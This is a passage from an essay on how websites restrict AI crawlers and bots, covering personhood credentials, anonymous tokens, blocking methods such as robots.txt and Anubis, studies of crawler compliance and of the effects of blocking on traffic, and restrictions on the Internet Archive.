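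These are sensible first steps, and they shut out very few people, but EFF itself calls them technically advanced and incomplete. Caching does little to help Wikimedia when crawlers request rarely read pages. Static files would help with old articles but not with a library catalogue, which has to run a fresh search for every query. Limiting requests from each address does little against a crawler that uses hundreds of thousands of them. Danielle Coffey, head of the publishers' trade group News/Media Alliance, told MediaPost that existing tools "simply aren't enough" against bots that disguise themselves. The group estimates that deceptive bots make up more than half the traffic on some publishers' sites, though it is lobbying for the federal bill and has reason to favour a high figure.

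These measures don't pay publishers anything, either. Masnick has suggested that AI companies fund journalists to write new material for training. Heer thinks this would amount to almost nothing because, as Masnick also says, no single writer's work matters much to a model trained on everything. Heer shares Masnick's sadness about a more closed web and does not claim to have a better plan. But Heer argues that the open web has always allowed access rules, since robots.txt is itself an open standard for stating them. People should be able to read a public page with any browser they like, but that right need not extend to every machine, and defensive measures are the only control publishers have for now.

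Lawsuits against AI companies and a general privacy law would address some of the problems that technical fixes miss. A privacy law could limit what companies keep about the people they check and what AI developers do with the personal data they scrape, but it would not lower a library's hosting bill. Lawsuits can bring compensation, and Anthropic proposed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. But few small sites could afford such a case, and settlements that large may keep AI companies with less money out of the market.

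Suing also requires a defendant, and a disguised crawler hides its operator. Critics who want the law to punish harmful conduct therefore need some way to identify the people responsible. EFF objects that the New York bill would let a publisher identify a crawler's operator without any evidence that the operator had broken the law. Requiring a site to show damage to its service before it could get a court order would meet much of that objection, and it would not affect The Markup's crawlers.

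## The case that better design removes most of the cost

Many of the harms described so far come from checks that reveal more than a site needs to know. A passport photo gives a name, a face and a date of birth to a site that only needed to check that the visitor wasn't a program. Supporters of better design see this as a fault in the tools, and argue that a service can learn that a visitor is one real person without learning which person, or anything else about them. Cryptographers have worked on credentials of this kind since the 1980s.

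### One person and nothing more

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) gave the idea its current name and definition in *Personhood credentials*. They require an issuer, such as a government office, to give each person at most one credential. They also require that the holder have a separate pseudonym at each service, and that nobody can link the pseudonyms, even if the issuer and all the services pool their records. The scheme relies on the fact that AI systems could not, at the time, show up in person or break modern cryptography.

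Designs vary, but a typical one works like this:

1. A person goes to an issuer, which checks that they are real and that it has not already given them a credential. It might use a tax number, a passport or a visit to an office.
2. The person's phone generates a long random number, the secret. The issuer signs the secret without seeing it.
3. When the person signs up to a service, the phone computes a pseudonym from the secret and the service's name. It sends the pseudonym along with a proof that an issuer signed the secret behind it.
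4. The service checks the proof. If it has no account under that pseudonym, it opens one.

The pseudonym comes from a simple formula:

pseudonym = F(secret, service)

F always gives the same result for the same inputs, and nobody can practically work backwards from the result to the secret. Suppose Alice's secret is 7, a forum's name corresponds to the number 4, and a dating site's name corresponds to 9. One suitable F raises the service's number to the power of the secret, divides by a fixed prime number and keeps the remainder. If the prime is 23, Alice's pseudonym at the forum is 8, the remainder when 4⁷ (16,384) is divided by 23. At the dating site it is 4, the remainder when 9⁷ (4,782,969) is divided by 23. If Alice tries to open a second forum account, the phone produces 8 again and the forum rejects it. The two sites can compare their lists, but nothing about 8 and 4 shows that they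 belong to the same person. With numbers this small, the sites could try every possible secret, but real systems use numbers so large that this would take impractically long.

Alice could still cheat by inventing a new secret for each account, so the forum needs to know that an issuer signed this one. Showing the secret would defeat the purpose, since anyone who saw it could compute Alice's pseudonym everywhere. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. It convinces someone that a statement is true and gives them no other information. The simplest case is a proof that Alice knows the secret behind pseudonym 8:

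1. Alice's phone picks a random number, say 3, and sends the forum the remainder of 4³, which is 18.
2. The forum replies with an unpredictable number of its own, say 2.
3. The phone adds its random number to twice the secret, which gives 17. The remainders of the powers of 4 repeat every eleven steps, so it sends only what is left after dividing by 11, which is 6.
4. The forum checks that 4⁶ and 18 × 8² leave the same remainder when divided by 23. Both leave 2.

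The forum can't work out that the secret is 7, because it never saw the random number, 3, and every possible secret would fit some random number. Someone who didn't know the secret could pass only by guessing the forum's number in advance. The chance of that is one in eleven here and practically zero with the much larger numbers used in real systems. Proving that an issuer signed the secret takes a longer calculation but rests on the same principle. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) describes a scheme that proves possession of a signed government document in under a second on a phone.

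With these credentials, a forum can limit each person to one account, and make a ban last, without knowing anyone's name. In 2017 a US public consultation on net neutrality received nearly 18 million comments generated by bots. A limit of one comment per credential would have made that much harder. But the credential doesn't show the forum that a person is typing. Alice could hand the account to an AI agent. Adler and colleagues accept that somebody could do this with a dating profile to run a scam, but they expect one fake profile to do less damage than hundreds. Porcelli also accepts that people could hand over their accounts, so "this is one real person" means that one real person is vouching for the visitor.

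The credential also hides only the information that passes through it. Two sites could still connect Alice's accounts by matching her IP address and browser fingerprint. A personhood credential adds no new way to track someone, but a site's visitors gain no privacy unless it stops using the existing ways.

Porcelli would add the date to the formula, so that Alice's pseudonym at each site changes, say, every month. The forum could then no longer connect what Alice read in March with what she read in April, but a ban would also last only until the end of the month.

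No one can use this version yet. European Union member states must offer residents a digital identity wallet by December 2026, and Porcelli would build on those wallets. But the published specifications for zero-knowledge proofs in the wallets leave out pseudonyms, and the EU's reference app does not switch the proofs on.

### Asking about abuse instead

Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) argues that whether a visitor is human is usually the wrong question, because sites welcome some bots and want to keep out some humans. Someone may have a browser summarise the news, or rely on a screen reader that behaves unlike an ordinary browser. A site under load mainly needs to know whether a visitor will make more requests than the site can handle, and a visitor can show that it won't without proving that it is human.

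Anonymous tokens let a site confirm that a visitor has passed a check, such as a puzzle, without identifying the visitor. A standard for them, called Privacy Pass, is already in wide use. After the visitor passes the check, the browser generates random numbers, disguises them mathematically and sends them to an issuer, which signs them without seeing the originals. This is a little like signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, so that the signature goes through to the page inside. The browser then removes the disguise and uses one signed number at each site it visits. The site can verify the signature, but neither the site nor the issuer can tell who received the number, because the issuer never saw it undisguised. Cloudflare handles billions of these tokens a day, mostly for services that hide users' IP addresses.

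If a site gives a visitor 100 plain tokens and the visitor starts flooding it during the first session, nobody can cancel the rest. Newer designs put a counter inside the credential. Mozilla's *PACT Anonymous Credentials for the Web* (2026) explains that a site can check that the counter is above some threshold, then raise it for good behaviour or lower it for bad, without seeing the exact value. A visitor can therefore show the site a good record while staying anonymous.

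PACT, a protocol backed by Google and Shopify, would extend this across the web. An organisation that already knows the user, such as a phone company or a VPN company they pay, acts as an Anchor and vouches for them. The user's browser exchanges that endorsement for a credential from a Moderator, which sets the limits for one or more sites. The Moderator learns that an Anchor it trusts has vouched for the user, but not which one, because the Anchor's name could reveal something private. It therefore can't give people with strong endorsements a better start than people with weak ones, so everyone begins at the level that the weakest accepted Anchor deserves.

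Under PACT, a person with three subscriptions might obtain three endorsements, so it would be a poor way to run an online vote, but a library that wants to keep its catalogue online probably doesn't need anything stricter. PACT also avoids the weakness of Google's phone-based check, since Mozilla rejects any design in which a manufacturer decides which software people may run. But PACT is still a proposal. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), who work for Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, submitted a first draft of the underlying design, *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, to the IETF in July 2026. Mozilla acknowledges that the system still needs rigorous privacy and security analysis.

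### Putting the promise in mathematics

Promises like "nobody can connect the pseudonyms" are hard to check. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) turns them into formal definitions. Cryptographers often do this by describing an imaginary, honest go-between that does exactly what users want and reveals nothing else. A real protocol is secure if an attacker gains no more from it than from the imaginary version. The paper defines three properties this way: that nobody can pass as several people, that a credential really belongs to a person, and that no one can link a person's activity in different places. It then presents efficient protocols that meet these definitions.

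They also added another kind of credential, which people issue to each other. An issuer establishes that Alice is unique, and colleagues or neighbours can vouch that they have dealt with her in real life. She can combine both in one zero-knowledge proof, and can add a fact such as her age range or university membership. Besides showing that she exists, the proof gives a service some evidence of her reputation, which the basic credential does not provide.

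The framework makes the cryptographic part of the argument much firmer. It assumes that the authorities issuing credentials are trustworthy, so it does not help when an issuer hands them out carelessly. A proof also cannot show that Alice kept the phone. Most of the serious objections concern these parts of the system, which depend on people and institutions behaving well.

### People whom no issuer serves

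Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850 million people have no official identity document. Refugees may struggle to get a credential or to keep one when they move. Porcelli acknowledges that a system built on EU wallets would exclude most people from outside the EU and anyone without a suitable phone.

The usual reply is to have many issuers, so that someone without a passport can enrol another way, such as through a nonprofit or through people who vouch for them. This helps, but people who use the alternatives face other demands. Some users of BrightID, a system based on social connections, complained in reviews that they could not find enough people to connect with. Proof of Humanity, another such system, requires a video of the applicant that anyone can watch.

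Mozilla answers that people without an endorsement could still solve a puzzle or create an account, as they do now, so PACT would leave them no worse off. This is reasonable at first, but Mozilla also argues that AI programs now solve the puzzles faster and more reliably than people do. Once most visitors have credentials, a site has little reason to keep an alternative that mainly lets in bots, and the people who still depend on it will be those whom no issuer serves.

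### Lending and selling

The best evidence about lent credentials comes from Idena, a blockchain project launched in 2019 that tried to give each person one account. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman describe it in *Compressed to 0*. Every one to three weeks, members had to solve six picture puzzles in two minutes. Everyone took the test at the same time, so that one person could not take it for two accounts. Bots did not manage to create fake accounts during the period studied.

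Operators on Idena paid people to solve the puzzles and hand over the keys to their accounts. By May 2022, 23 operators, less than 0.6 percent of separate participants, controlled at least 40 percent of accounts and about 48 percent of rewards. Three of them controlled about 19 percent of accounts. An account earned $2 to $14 per round of puzzles, enough to make renting it worthwhile. Nikulin, who founded Idena, and Berman, who holds its tokens, had no obvious reason to make the project look bad.

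Supporters can reply that Idena, unlike a library catalogue, paid its members. Renting credentials also costs far more than paying people to solve CAPTCHAs. Porcelli cites research showing that by 2010 people would solve CAPTCHAs for as little as a dollar per thousand, or $100 for 100,000. If people lent their credentials for $2 each, 100,000 credentials would cost $200,000, and a crawler operator would have to find 100,000 people willing to lend them. That should deter most operators, although each rented credential can serve for many requests. It would not deter someone trying to swing a valuable vote. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) states that the guarantees of personhood systems hold only to the extent that nobody can resell, share or automate the credentials.

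Adler and colleagues propose requiring people to verify themselves again periodically, so that a stolen or rented credential stops working. Idena required this too, but its members came back and solved the puzzles for their operators. Checking more often, or by face scan, would make renting more awkward, though every extra check reduces the privacy the credential was meant to provide.

### Issuers and the iris scans

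An issuer could refuse people, create fake credentials for itself, or change its rules after millions have come to depend on it. Adler and colleagues recommend several competing issuers, so that none has that much power. But if a site accepts five issuers and each gives out one credential per person, one person could open five accounts there. They consider this an acceptable tradeoff, since five fake accounts do far less harm than five thousand.

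World is the largest private project that tries to give each person exactly one credential. Sam Altman, who also leads OpenAI, co-founded it with Alex Blania. People enrol by looking into a device called the Orb, which photographs their irises and turns the pattern into a code. World uses the code to recognise anyone who tries to enrol twice, and says that the Orb then deletes the images. Users can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show a website that they have enrolled. World also gives them some of its cryptocurrency.

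World reported nearly 38 million users at the end of 2025, but only 17,827,388 of them had verified themselves with an eye scan, according to Larkin and DiResta's *A Landscape Survey of Private Digital Credentials* (2026). The proportion was about the same in April 2025, when Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs* reported 26.1 million accounts and 12.35 million verified people. A year later, the company's figure for sign-ups was about 17.9 million, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). If that figure counts the same people as the verified total from the end of 2025, World's verified user base barely grew in early 2026. Its rival Humanity Protocol advertised more than 8 million identities, until its founder admitted that only about a million people had completed verification and that many of the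 others were bots.

Regulators have objected to World's enrolment. In November 2025, Thailand's data protection authority ordered World to delete more than 1.2 million iris records and suspend its operations there, according to DL News' *Sam Altman deepens World's ties with Tinder, Zoom to fight bots*. Colombia ordered World's "immediate and permanent closure" for breaking data protection law. Larkin and DiResta add that authorities in Kenya and the Philippines have disputed World's claims about deletion or blocked it over privacy. Adler and colleagues note that some earlier restrictions elsewhere did not last.

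These disputes are about the first step, in which the issuer checks the person. The proof that a user later shows to a website may reveal nothing, but it can't undo any loss of privacy at the Orb. An issuer that promises one credential per person must also keep some record of everyone it has served so that it can recognise them if they return. How much privacy people lose therefore depends a great deal on what they enrol with. A government that already holds a register of its residents could issue credentials without collecting anything new, and Adler and colleagues stress that a system need not use biometrics. Woodruff and colleagues' point that a simpler method might have worked in refugee camps at less risk also applies to World.

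### What a state could still do

Using an official register gives the state a larger role. In Porcelli's design, the state can find out who has obtained tokens and how often, but not which sites they visit. It can also revoke someone's identity document, which stops them from getting more tokens. For most readers in a democracy, this exposure seems fairly small, and much smaller than a log of every site where they showed a passport. A dissident might see it differently, because a government could silence them by cutting off their access without knowing what they read. Adler and colleagues warn that hostile governments could limit access to credentials for this purpose.

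The formula for pseudonyms creates a further risk. It always gives the same result for a given service, so anyone who obtains Alice's secret can work out her pseudonym there and look for it. Police who force Alice to unlock her phone could extract her secret, the number 7, or have the phone log in to the forum, and they would find the account numbered 8 even if she had deleted the forum's app. Someone with several ordinary accounts and no credential can at least deny that one of them is theirs.

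Designers can reduce this danger by locking the secret in a phone chip that never releases it, though that does not help someone who is forced to unlock the phone. Anonymous tokens are safer here, because a spent token is a random number that the browser can delete. A site that only needs to limit requests therefore has a good reason to use tokens instead of personhood credentials, at least where its readers might face this kind of pressure.

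### What people think they are agreeing to

Ide and Sharma (2025) interviewed 23 people for *Personhood Credentials* in October 2024. Most were graduates, and about two-thirds had a technology background. After a short video, all could state what the credentials are for, up from 85 percent beforehand. Their expectations about privacy were much less accurate. One participant worried that an employer who received only the credential would learn more than that. Another proposed that every issuer keep a synchronised copy of everyone's documents so that the others would notice misuse, which would multiply the records that the credentials are supposed to make unnecessary. Several suggested using repeated face or fingerprint scans, or blocking unfamiliar locations, to stop people from sharing credentials. Those measures would bring back much of the tracking.

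Some suspicions were justified. One woman reasoned that if World could recognise her on a later visit, it must still be keeping some data from her iris. She was right, even if World keeps a code and not a picture. She preferred email because she knew what information an email provider had about her.

Participants also wanted different issuers for different purposes. Most trusted governments for banking and health care, but one did not want a government credential for social media because it might add more surveillance. The sample is small, and people with less technical knowledge would probably find the system more confusing. Supporters can reasonably reply that encryption protects online bank payments even though few customers understand it either. But consent matters more when someone hands over an iris scan, and a user who can't tell a private check from an intrusive one may fall for a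 fake. Adler and colleagues foresee sites that trick people into uploading identity documents by offering fake credential renewals.

### When checking costs nothing

The most difficult objection is that better design could make checks so easy that too many sites adopt them. Today a site that demands a passport photo loses visitors and holds a file that thieves would like to steal, which discourages sites from asking without a good reason. A silent check that reveals nothing has neither drawback, so a newspaper, a recipe site and a discussion group for people with an embarrassing illness might all switch it on. A person whose credential has failed, or who never had one, would then find most of the web closed.

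Cloudflare raises this problem about its own work, warning that tools for proving something can become tools for requiring it. A token that now shows somebody solved a puzzle could later show that they own an approved device. Cloudflare's proposed test is whether anyone in the world can build their own device and browser, run any operating system and still reach the web. If a design fails that test, it says, "we should stop". The test is a good one, but nobody has to apply it, and the companies that would judge the result also sell or build the checks.

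This could happen even if the credentials were voluntary. Adler and colleagues point out that if trustworthy people can easily verify their AI agents, others will start to suspect unverified agents. They see this as useful because it gives honest users a reason to take part. The same reasoning applies to people, and they worry that readers may dismiss what someone writes because that person has no credential.

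Cloudflare replies that sites are adding access checks anyway, and that without anonymous proofs they will use fingerprinting, logins and bans on VPNs. That is persuasive wherever a site would otherwise have asked for more. Replacing a passport upload with a personhood credential clearly leaves people better off, and replacing a login wall with a rate-limit token probably does too. But someone who could previously open the page without any check is no better off. Engineers can't settle which case is more common, because that depends on what sites choose to demand.

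The law could preserve some of the reluctance to check identity that the inconvenience of checks now creates. India's Supreme Court barred banks from requiring customers to use Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, to open an account. Adler and colleagues ask whether services that may not demand a government document should also be barred from demanding a credential based on one. Such a rule would have to come early, since sites that have relied on a free check for years will resist giving it up.

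## Whether blocking AI crawlers works, and what it takes from everyone else

Few sites can ask visitors for an anonymous credential yet, so a site that has trouble with AI crawlers usually chooses among four kinds of block: a robots.txt file, refusal by the server or its hosting service, a computational puzzle, and a login wall. The ones later in this list are harder for a crawler to pass, but they get in the way of more people.

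### From a request to a locked door

A site owner can name a crawler in the robots.txt file and list the parts of the site it should not visit. A newspaper can forbid GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, and still let Googlebot index its pages for search. The file does not change the site for readers, but crawlers can ignore it.

With active blocking, the site refuses to send the page to a crawler. The owner's server, or a service such as Cloudflare that stands in front of it, checks the name a program sends, the network it comes from and how it behaves, and returns an error message or a test if it suspects a crawler. This works without the operator's cooperation, but only if the site recognises the crawler. Apple's and Google's crawlers each serve both search and AI, so a site that blocks either one blocks it for both uses. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used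 To Crawl*, point out that these two companies accept an opt-out from training alone only through special entries in robots.txt, so a site with a good blocker still needs the file.

A proof-of-work challenge makes each visitor's computer do a small calculation before the page loads. The best-known example is Anubis, a free program that the developer Xe Iaso released in January 2025. The site sends the browser a random string of text. The browser adds a number to the string and puts the result through a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length string of digits and letters that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. The browser tries different numbers until the output begins with enough zeros. Each position has 16 possible values, so an output with four leading zeros turns up about once in 16⁴, or 65,536, tries. The site needs only one calculation to check the answer.

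A laptop that makes a million tries a second solves a four-zero puzzle in less than a tenth of a second. An old phone that makes 50,000 takes more than a second, and about 20 seconds if the site requires five zeros. A crawler that solved a four-zero puzzle for each of a million pages would need about 18 hours on one such laptop, which is not much for a company that trains AI models. The calculation is therefore probably not what stops most crawlers. Many don't run the code in web pages, so they never start the puzzle.

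GNOME, a project that makes a desktop for Linux computers, put its code-hosting site behind Anubis in March 2025. Bart Piotrowski, one of its administrators, reported that over about two and a half hours, only 3 percent of 81,000 requests passed. That greatly reduces the load on a server, but the other 97 percent did not necessarily all come from bots. Some may have come from people who gave up waiting or who turn off scripts to protect their privacy.

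A login wall is the strongest of the four, because a program without an account can't read the pages. But it also blocks search engines, archives, and people without accounts who follow a link to read a single page.

### Which crawlers obey

Liu's group tested whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt by setting up two small websites, one that forbade all crawlers and one that forbade AI crawlers by name. They linked to both sites from their own pages and recorded every request from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited, and seven obeyed, including GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's crawler. Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, read robots.txt and collected pages anyway. The ninth, ChatGPT-User, fetches pages when somebody asks ChatGPT a question. It visited once without reading the file, although it obeyed when the researchers prompted ChatGPT.

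This looks much better than what the libraries and museums in Weinberg's survey found: many AI bots ignored robots.txt. Both accounts may be right, because the researchers could count only crawlers that gave a recognisable name, and many of the bots that overload library catalogues hide theirs. The two test sites were also tiny, with some text and a few pictures, so there was little for a crawler to collect. The experiment is good evidence that most large AI companies keep their promises when they crawl under their own names, but it can't show how much crawling happens under other names.

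Crawlers used by smaller developers followed robots.txt less often. In November 2024 the researchers tested apps that other companies had built on top of ChatGPT by asking each app to read a page on the test sites. They identified 23 crawlers behind these apps. Only one reliably read and obeyed robots.txt, and 20 never requested the file. This may not count as disobedience, because the standard does not clearly cover a program that fetches one page because a person asked for it. Masnick, discussing the editing tool Lex, complained that publishers treat this kind of reading as bulk copying.

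A voluntary system also helps only the people who can use it. Liu's team surveyed 203 artists, and 59 percent had never heard of robots.txt. Of the 38 who knew of it and had their own websites, 27 had not used it, mostly because they did not know how. The researchers also looked at 1,182 artists' websites, more than three-quarters of which ran on eight hosting services. Only one of the eight, the paid version of Wix, let customers edit the file directly, and no artist in the sample had done so.

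Squarespace, another of the eight, offered a simple switch to opt out of AI crawling. It promised customers that "your site won't be scanned to train AI models", though the switch only changed robots.txt. Only 17 percent of the artists on Squarespace had turned it on, whereas three-quarters of the survey respondents who had just learned about robots.txt said they would probably use it. Part of this gap may come from who answered the survey, since the researchers recruited through artists' own networks and 83 percent of respondents had already done something to protect their work from AI, such as posting smaller images.

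In October 2024, the researchers visited the 10,000 most popular websites, first as an ordinary browser and then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers, to measure how common active blocking was. About 14 percent of the sites refused the crawlers. Hardly any of those sites also listed the two names in robots.txt, so even a crawler that obeyed the file would usually have tried to visit and been refused. On their own site, the researchers found that Cloudflare's one-click AI block stopped 17 AI crawlers, but Cloudflare had not published the list, and owners could not tell which crawlers still got through. Fewer than 6 percent of the popular Cloudflare sites had turned the feature on. That figure is out of date, because Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on newly added sites in July 2025.

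Liu's team concluded that active blocking protects a site better than robots.txt does. This is true for a crawler like Bytespider, which identifies itself but ignores robots.txt. The advantage is smaller for the other large companies' crawlers, because a crawler that identifies itself usually obeys robots.txt as well. Libraries most need the extra protection against disguised crawlers, and a test based on names can't measure that protection.

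### Pages that crawlers already have

A block also comes too late for pages that someone has already collected. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured this with planted facts. The researchers set up 20 websites about fictional people and companies, and left ten blanks in the text of each. For each new visitor, the server filled the blanks with details that it gave to no one else. One crawler might receive a page saying that Alice came from New York, and another a page saying that she came from Los Angeles.

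After two months the researchers asked 22 chatbots about these people and companies. A chatbot that placed Alice in Los Angeles must have got its information, directly or indirectly, from the second crawler, unless it had produced the detail by chance. To guard against coincidence, the researchers required at least two matching details before they drew a connection. Each detail came from a pool of more than a thousand, so the odds of two chance matches were roughly one in a million. Four chatbots never returned anything from the sites, which left 18.

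More than half of the 18 chatbots repeated details that the server had given only to a search engine's crawler. In several cases the chatbot's maker had never said publicly that it relied on that search engine. Six repeated details that the server had given to visitors that looked like ordinary browsers. A chatbot may therefore still repeat a site's contents from a search index even if the owner forbids every AI crawler by name.

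The researchers then took half the sites offline and used robots.txt to forbid all crawlers on the rest. They questioned the chatbots again one and two weeks later. Twelve of the 18 still returned content from both groups of sites. Duck.ai, DuckDuckGo's chatbot, was the only one that stopped returning content from both groups as soon as the sites changed and started again once they were restored.

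The result from Seiden and colleagues doesn't show that the chatbots disobeyed robots.txt. The file tells crawlers which pages they may fetch, and it doesn't cover copies they already hold. The study did not test a site that had forbidden crawlers from its first day, and two weeks is a short time for a search engine to drop a page. The result is most relevant to owners who block crawlers after years of allowing them, as most publishers did. They can probably limit future collection, but to disappear from chatbots soon they might have to leave search engines too, which few sites can do without.

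### What a block costs the publisher

Many publishers blocked AI crawlers without knowing how this would affect their audience. Zhao and Berman (2026) tried to measure the effect in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*. They have revised the paper several times, and the April 2026 version is titled *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*.

Comparing a newspaper's traffic before and after its block would be misleading, since news traffic moves with elections, wars and holidays. Zhao and Berman therefore used a method called difference-in-differences. They took the change in traffic at publishers that blocked and subtracted the change over the same period at publishers that had not:

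effect = (change in log visits at blockers) − (change in log visits at non-blockers)

Suppose a newspaper's weekly visits fall from 1,000,000 to 950,000 after it blocks, while visits to newspapers without a block rise by 2 percent. Without its block, the first newspaper would presumably have reached 1,020,000 visits, so the estimated loss is about 7 percent. In logarithms, the calculation is −0.051 − 0.020 = −0.071. Logarithms measure changes as proportions, so CNN's billions of visits don't dominate the estimate.

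Publishers began blocking AI crawlers in mid-2023 but did so at different times, so a newspaper that blocked in December could serve as a comparison for one that blocked in August. This method assumes that traffic to earlier and later blockers would have moved in parallel if nobody had blocked. Nobody can observe that directly, but Zhao and Berman checked the weeks before each block and found no sign that traffic to the two groups was already diverging.

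According to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital advertising, the April version covers 30 large news sites, 24 of which blocked at least one AI crawler. It uses traffic data from SimilarWeb and Semrush, which estimate total visits, and from Comscore, which records what a panel of American households opens on desktop computers. The estimated losses within six weeks were about 7.1, 6.7 and 6.3 percent. The Comscore figure matters because a household panel contains no crawlers, so a loss there can't just be the blocked bots disappearing from the count. But the SimilarWeb estimate is consistent with a loss anywhere from under 1 percent to about 13 percent, and the other two are consistent with no loss at all.

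Zhao and Berman first estimated the loss at 23 percent, then at 10 percent in a draft dated February 2026 and 7 percent in the April version. PPC Land attributes the drop to a change from monthly to weekly measurement and to an updated method. The 23 percent version followed publishers for months after they blocked and compared them only with publishers that would block later. As more publishers blocked, fewer remained for comparison, and unrelated changes had more time to build up. The February draft used weekly data over 12 weeks and added publishers that never blocked to the comparison. The April version shortened the window to six weeks.

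It isn't clear how much each change contributed. If the damage from a block builds slowly, a six-week window will miss some of it. But the effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks, so the loss may have been temporary or become too hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Even the latest estimate warrants some caution, because reasonable changes of method reduced it by two-thirds.

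To check the new figure, Zhao and Berman gave publishers random or invented blocking dates, 50 times in each of three designs, and never got a loss as large as with the real dates. They also looked for other changes that publishers made to robots.txt at the same time. Nineteen of the 24 had made none, and the others had made only small ones. The robots.txt check is reassuring, but it would not reveal a stricter paywall or a cut in marketing at the same time.

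They attribute the loss to chatbots no longer mentioning newspapers that block them, so that people who stop coming across a newspaper's name stop visiting it. Clicks from chatbots were too rare before May 2024 to account for 7 percent of a large newspaper's audience. But the timing doesn't fit this explanation well. A block on a training crawler doesn't change a model that already exists, so it could hardly have changed what chatbots said within six weeks. A block on crawlers that fetch live pages could have, but fairly few people used chatbots to read the news in 2023. PPC Land also cites a March 2026 study by the marketing company BuzzStream, in which about 70 percent of the large news sites that blocked ChatGPT's live crawler still appeared among the sources that AI systems cited. If blocked newspapers keep appearing, lost exposure explains less of the loss.

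Raptive, an advertising company, by contrast compared 6,000 sites and found no significant effect. Griffin reports that average traffic differed by no more than 1 percent between sites that blocked and sites that did not, but gives no margin of error and little detail about the method. Raptive's sites are mostly run by independent creators, and in the April version of Zhao and Berman's paper the loss from blocking is concentrated among the largest publishers. The loss is smaller and not statistically significant for publishers ranked 51 to 100 by traffic, and it becomes a gain for those ranked 101 to 500. Both findings may therefore be correct, each for its own kind of site.

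Raptive has a stake in the answer. Bannister explains in *How blocking AI bots paves the way for fair compensation* that the company wants to make scraping so expensive that AI companies would rather pay publishers. Raptive also helps to steer Really Simple Licensing, a standard that lets sites state their terms for AI use. Bannister argues that blocking "only works if enough of us get involved", so the company would have reason to play down evidence that blocking hurts publishers. But Raptive earns its money from advertisements on publishers' sites, so it would also lose money if their traffic fell. According to Bannister, less than 0.2 percent of that traffic comes from ChatGPT, so a small site gives up very few visitors by blocking it.

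### What remains for the models to read

Reputable news sites have blocked AI crawlers far more often than unreliable ones, so models may learn from worse material. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news sources by hand. In May 2025, among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0 percent of the reputable sites completely blocked at least one AI crawler, up from 23 percent in September 2023, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. The reputable sites named an average of 15.5 AI crawlers in these files, and the misinformation sites fewer than one.

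Reputable and misinformation sites differ much less in active blocking than in what they declare in robots.txt. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested pages under the name ClaudeBot, 24.8 percent of the reputable sites and 25.6 percent of the misinformation sites refused. Of the misinformation sites that refused both of Anthropic's crawlers, only one had also listed them in robots.txt. Hosting companies may have been blocking the crawlers without the site owners having thought about it. Misinformation sites declare fewer restrictions, but they may not be much more open in practice to crawlers like ClaudeBot.

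A few sites want to be in the training data. Liu and colleagues found 79 popular sites that explicitly invited GPTBot to crawl them. Some were right-wing misinformation sites that may have hoped to spread their claims through chatbots, and others were shops that probably wanted customers.

None of this shows that models have become less accurate. Steinacker-Olsztyn's team could not see what goes into any company's training data, and developers filter what they collect. Some publishers let crawlers back in after signing licensing deals. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 popular sites removed their restrictions on GPTBot, including titles from Condé Nast and Dotdash Meredith, which had licensed their articles to OpenAI. As Masnick expected, large developers can therefore buy much of the reputable news that robots.txt keeps from others.

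### Researchers on the wrong side of the block

Researchers had worried for some time about the effect on universities. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre and colleagues audited 14,000 web domains that supply text to widely used training datasets. They found that within a year robots.txt had put off limits about 5 percent of the text in one of these datasets, C4, and more than 28 percent of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. Sites' terms of service restricted 45 percent of C4. Many sites' terms forbade what their robots.txt files allowed. The restrictions applied to academic and non-commercial projects as well as to AI companies.

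Longpre's team was only partly right to expect that restrictions would keep rising. Liu's team found that the trend had leveled off among the very largest sites by late 2024, and that some had removed their blocks. Steinacker-Olsztyn's team found that reputable news sites were still adding blocks in 2025. By then, about 48 percent of the reputable news sites blocked Common Crawl, which many researchers rely on.

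Blocking also hinders the researchers who study it. About 15 percent of the 10,000 popular sites that Liu's team visited turned away their automated browser even when it used an ordinary Chrome name, so the team could not learn how those sites treat AI crawlers. ArtStation and Carbonmade, two hosting services popular with artists, put a puzzle in front of every automated request. When Steinacker-Olsztyn's team sent plain requests for homepages, roughly one in eight of the reputable sites that were otherwise working did not return a normal page.

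These researchers relied on web archives for historical data. Liu's team traced robots.txt files through Common Crawl's stored copies. Steinacker-Olsztyn's team used the Internet Archive's copies, as did Zhao and Berman when they counted how many pages newspapers had published. Much of what is known about the spread of blocking therefore comes from archives that a growing number of sites block.

### The Internet Archive

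Reddit was one of the first large sites to restrict the Internet Archive over AI. In August 2025 it told The Verge that the Wayback Machine, the Archive's tool for saving and viewing web pages, would be able to save only Reddit's homepage. Reddit said AI companies had broken its rules by taking its posts from the Wayback Machine, but it did not name the companies or publish its evidence. It also wanted the Archive to respect users' decisions to delete what they had written. Reddit had a commercial motive too, since it sells access to its posts to Google and OpenAI.

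News publishers then restricted the Internet Archive's access too. In January 2026, Andrew Deck and Hanaa' Tameez of the journalism site Nieman Lab counted 241 news sites in nine countries that disallowed at least one of the Archive's crawlers in robots.txt. The *New York Times* blocked the crawlers entirely. The *Financial Times* blocked them, like other bots, from its paywalled articles. The *Guardian* removed its article pages from the Wayback Machine but left its homepages and topic pages.

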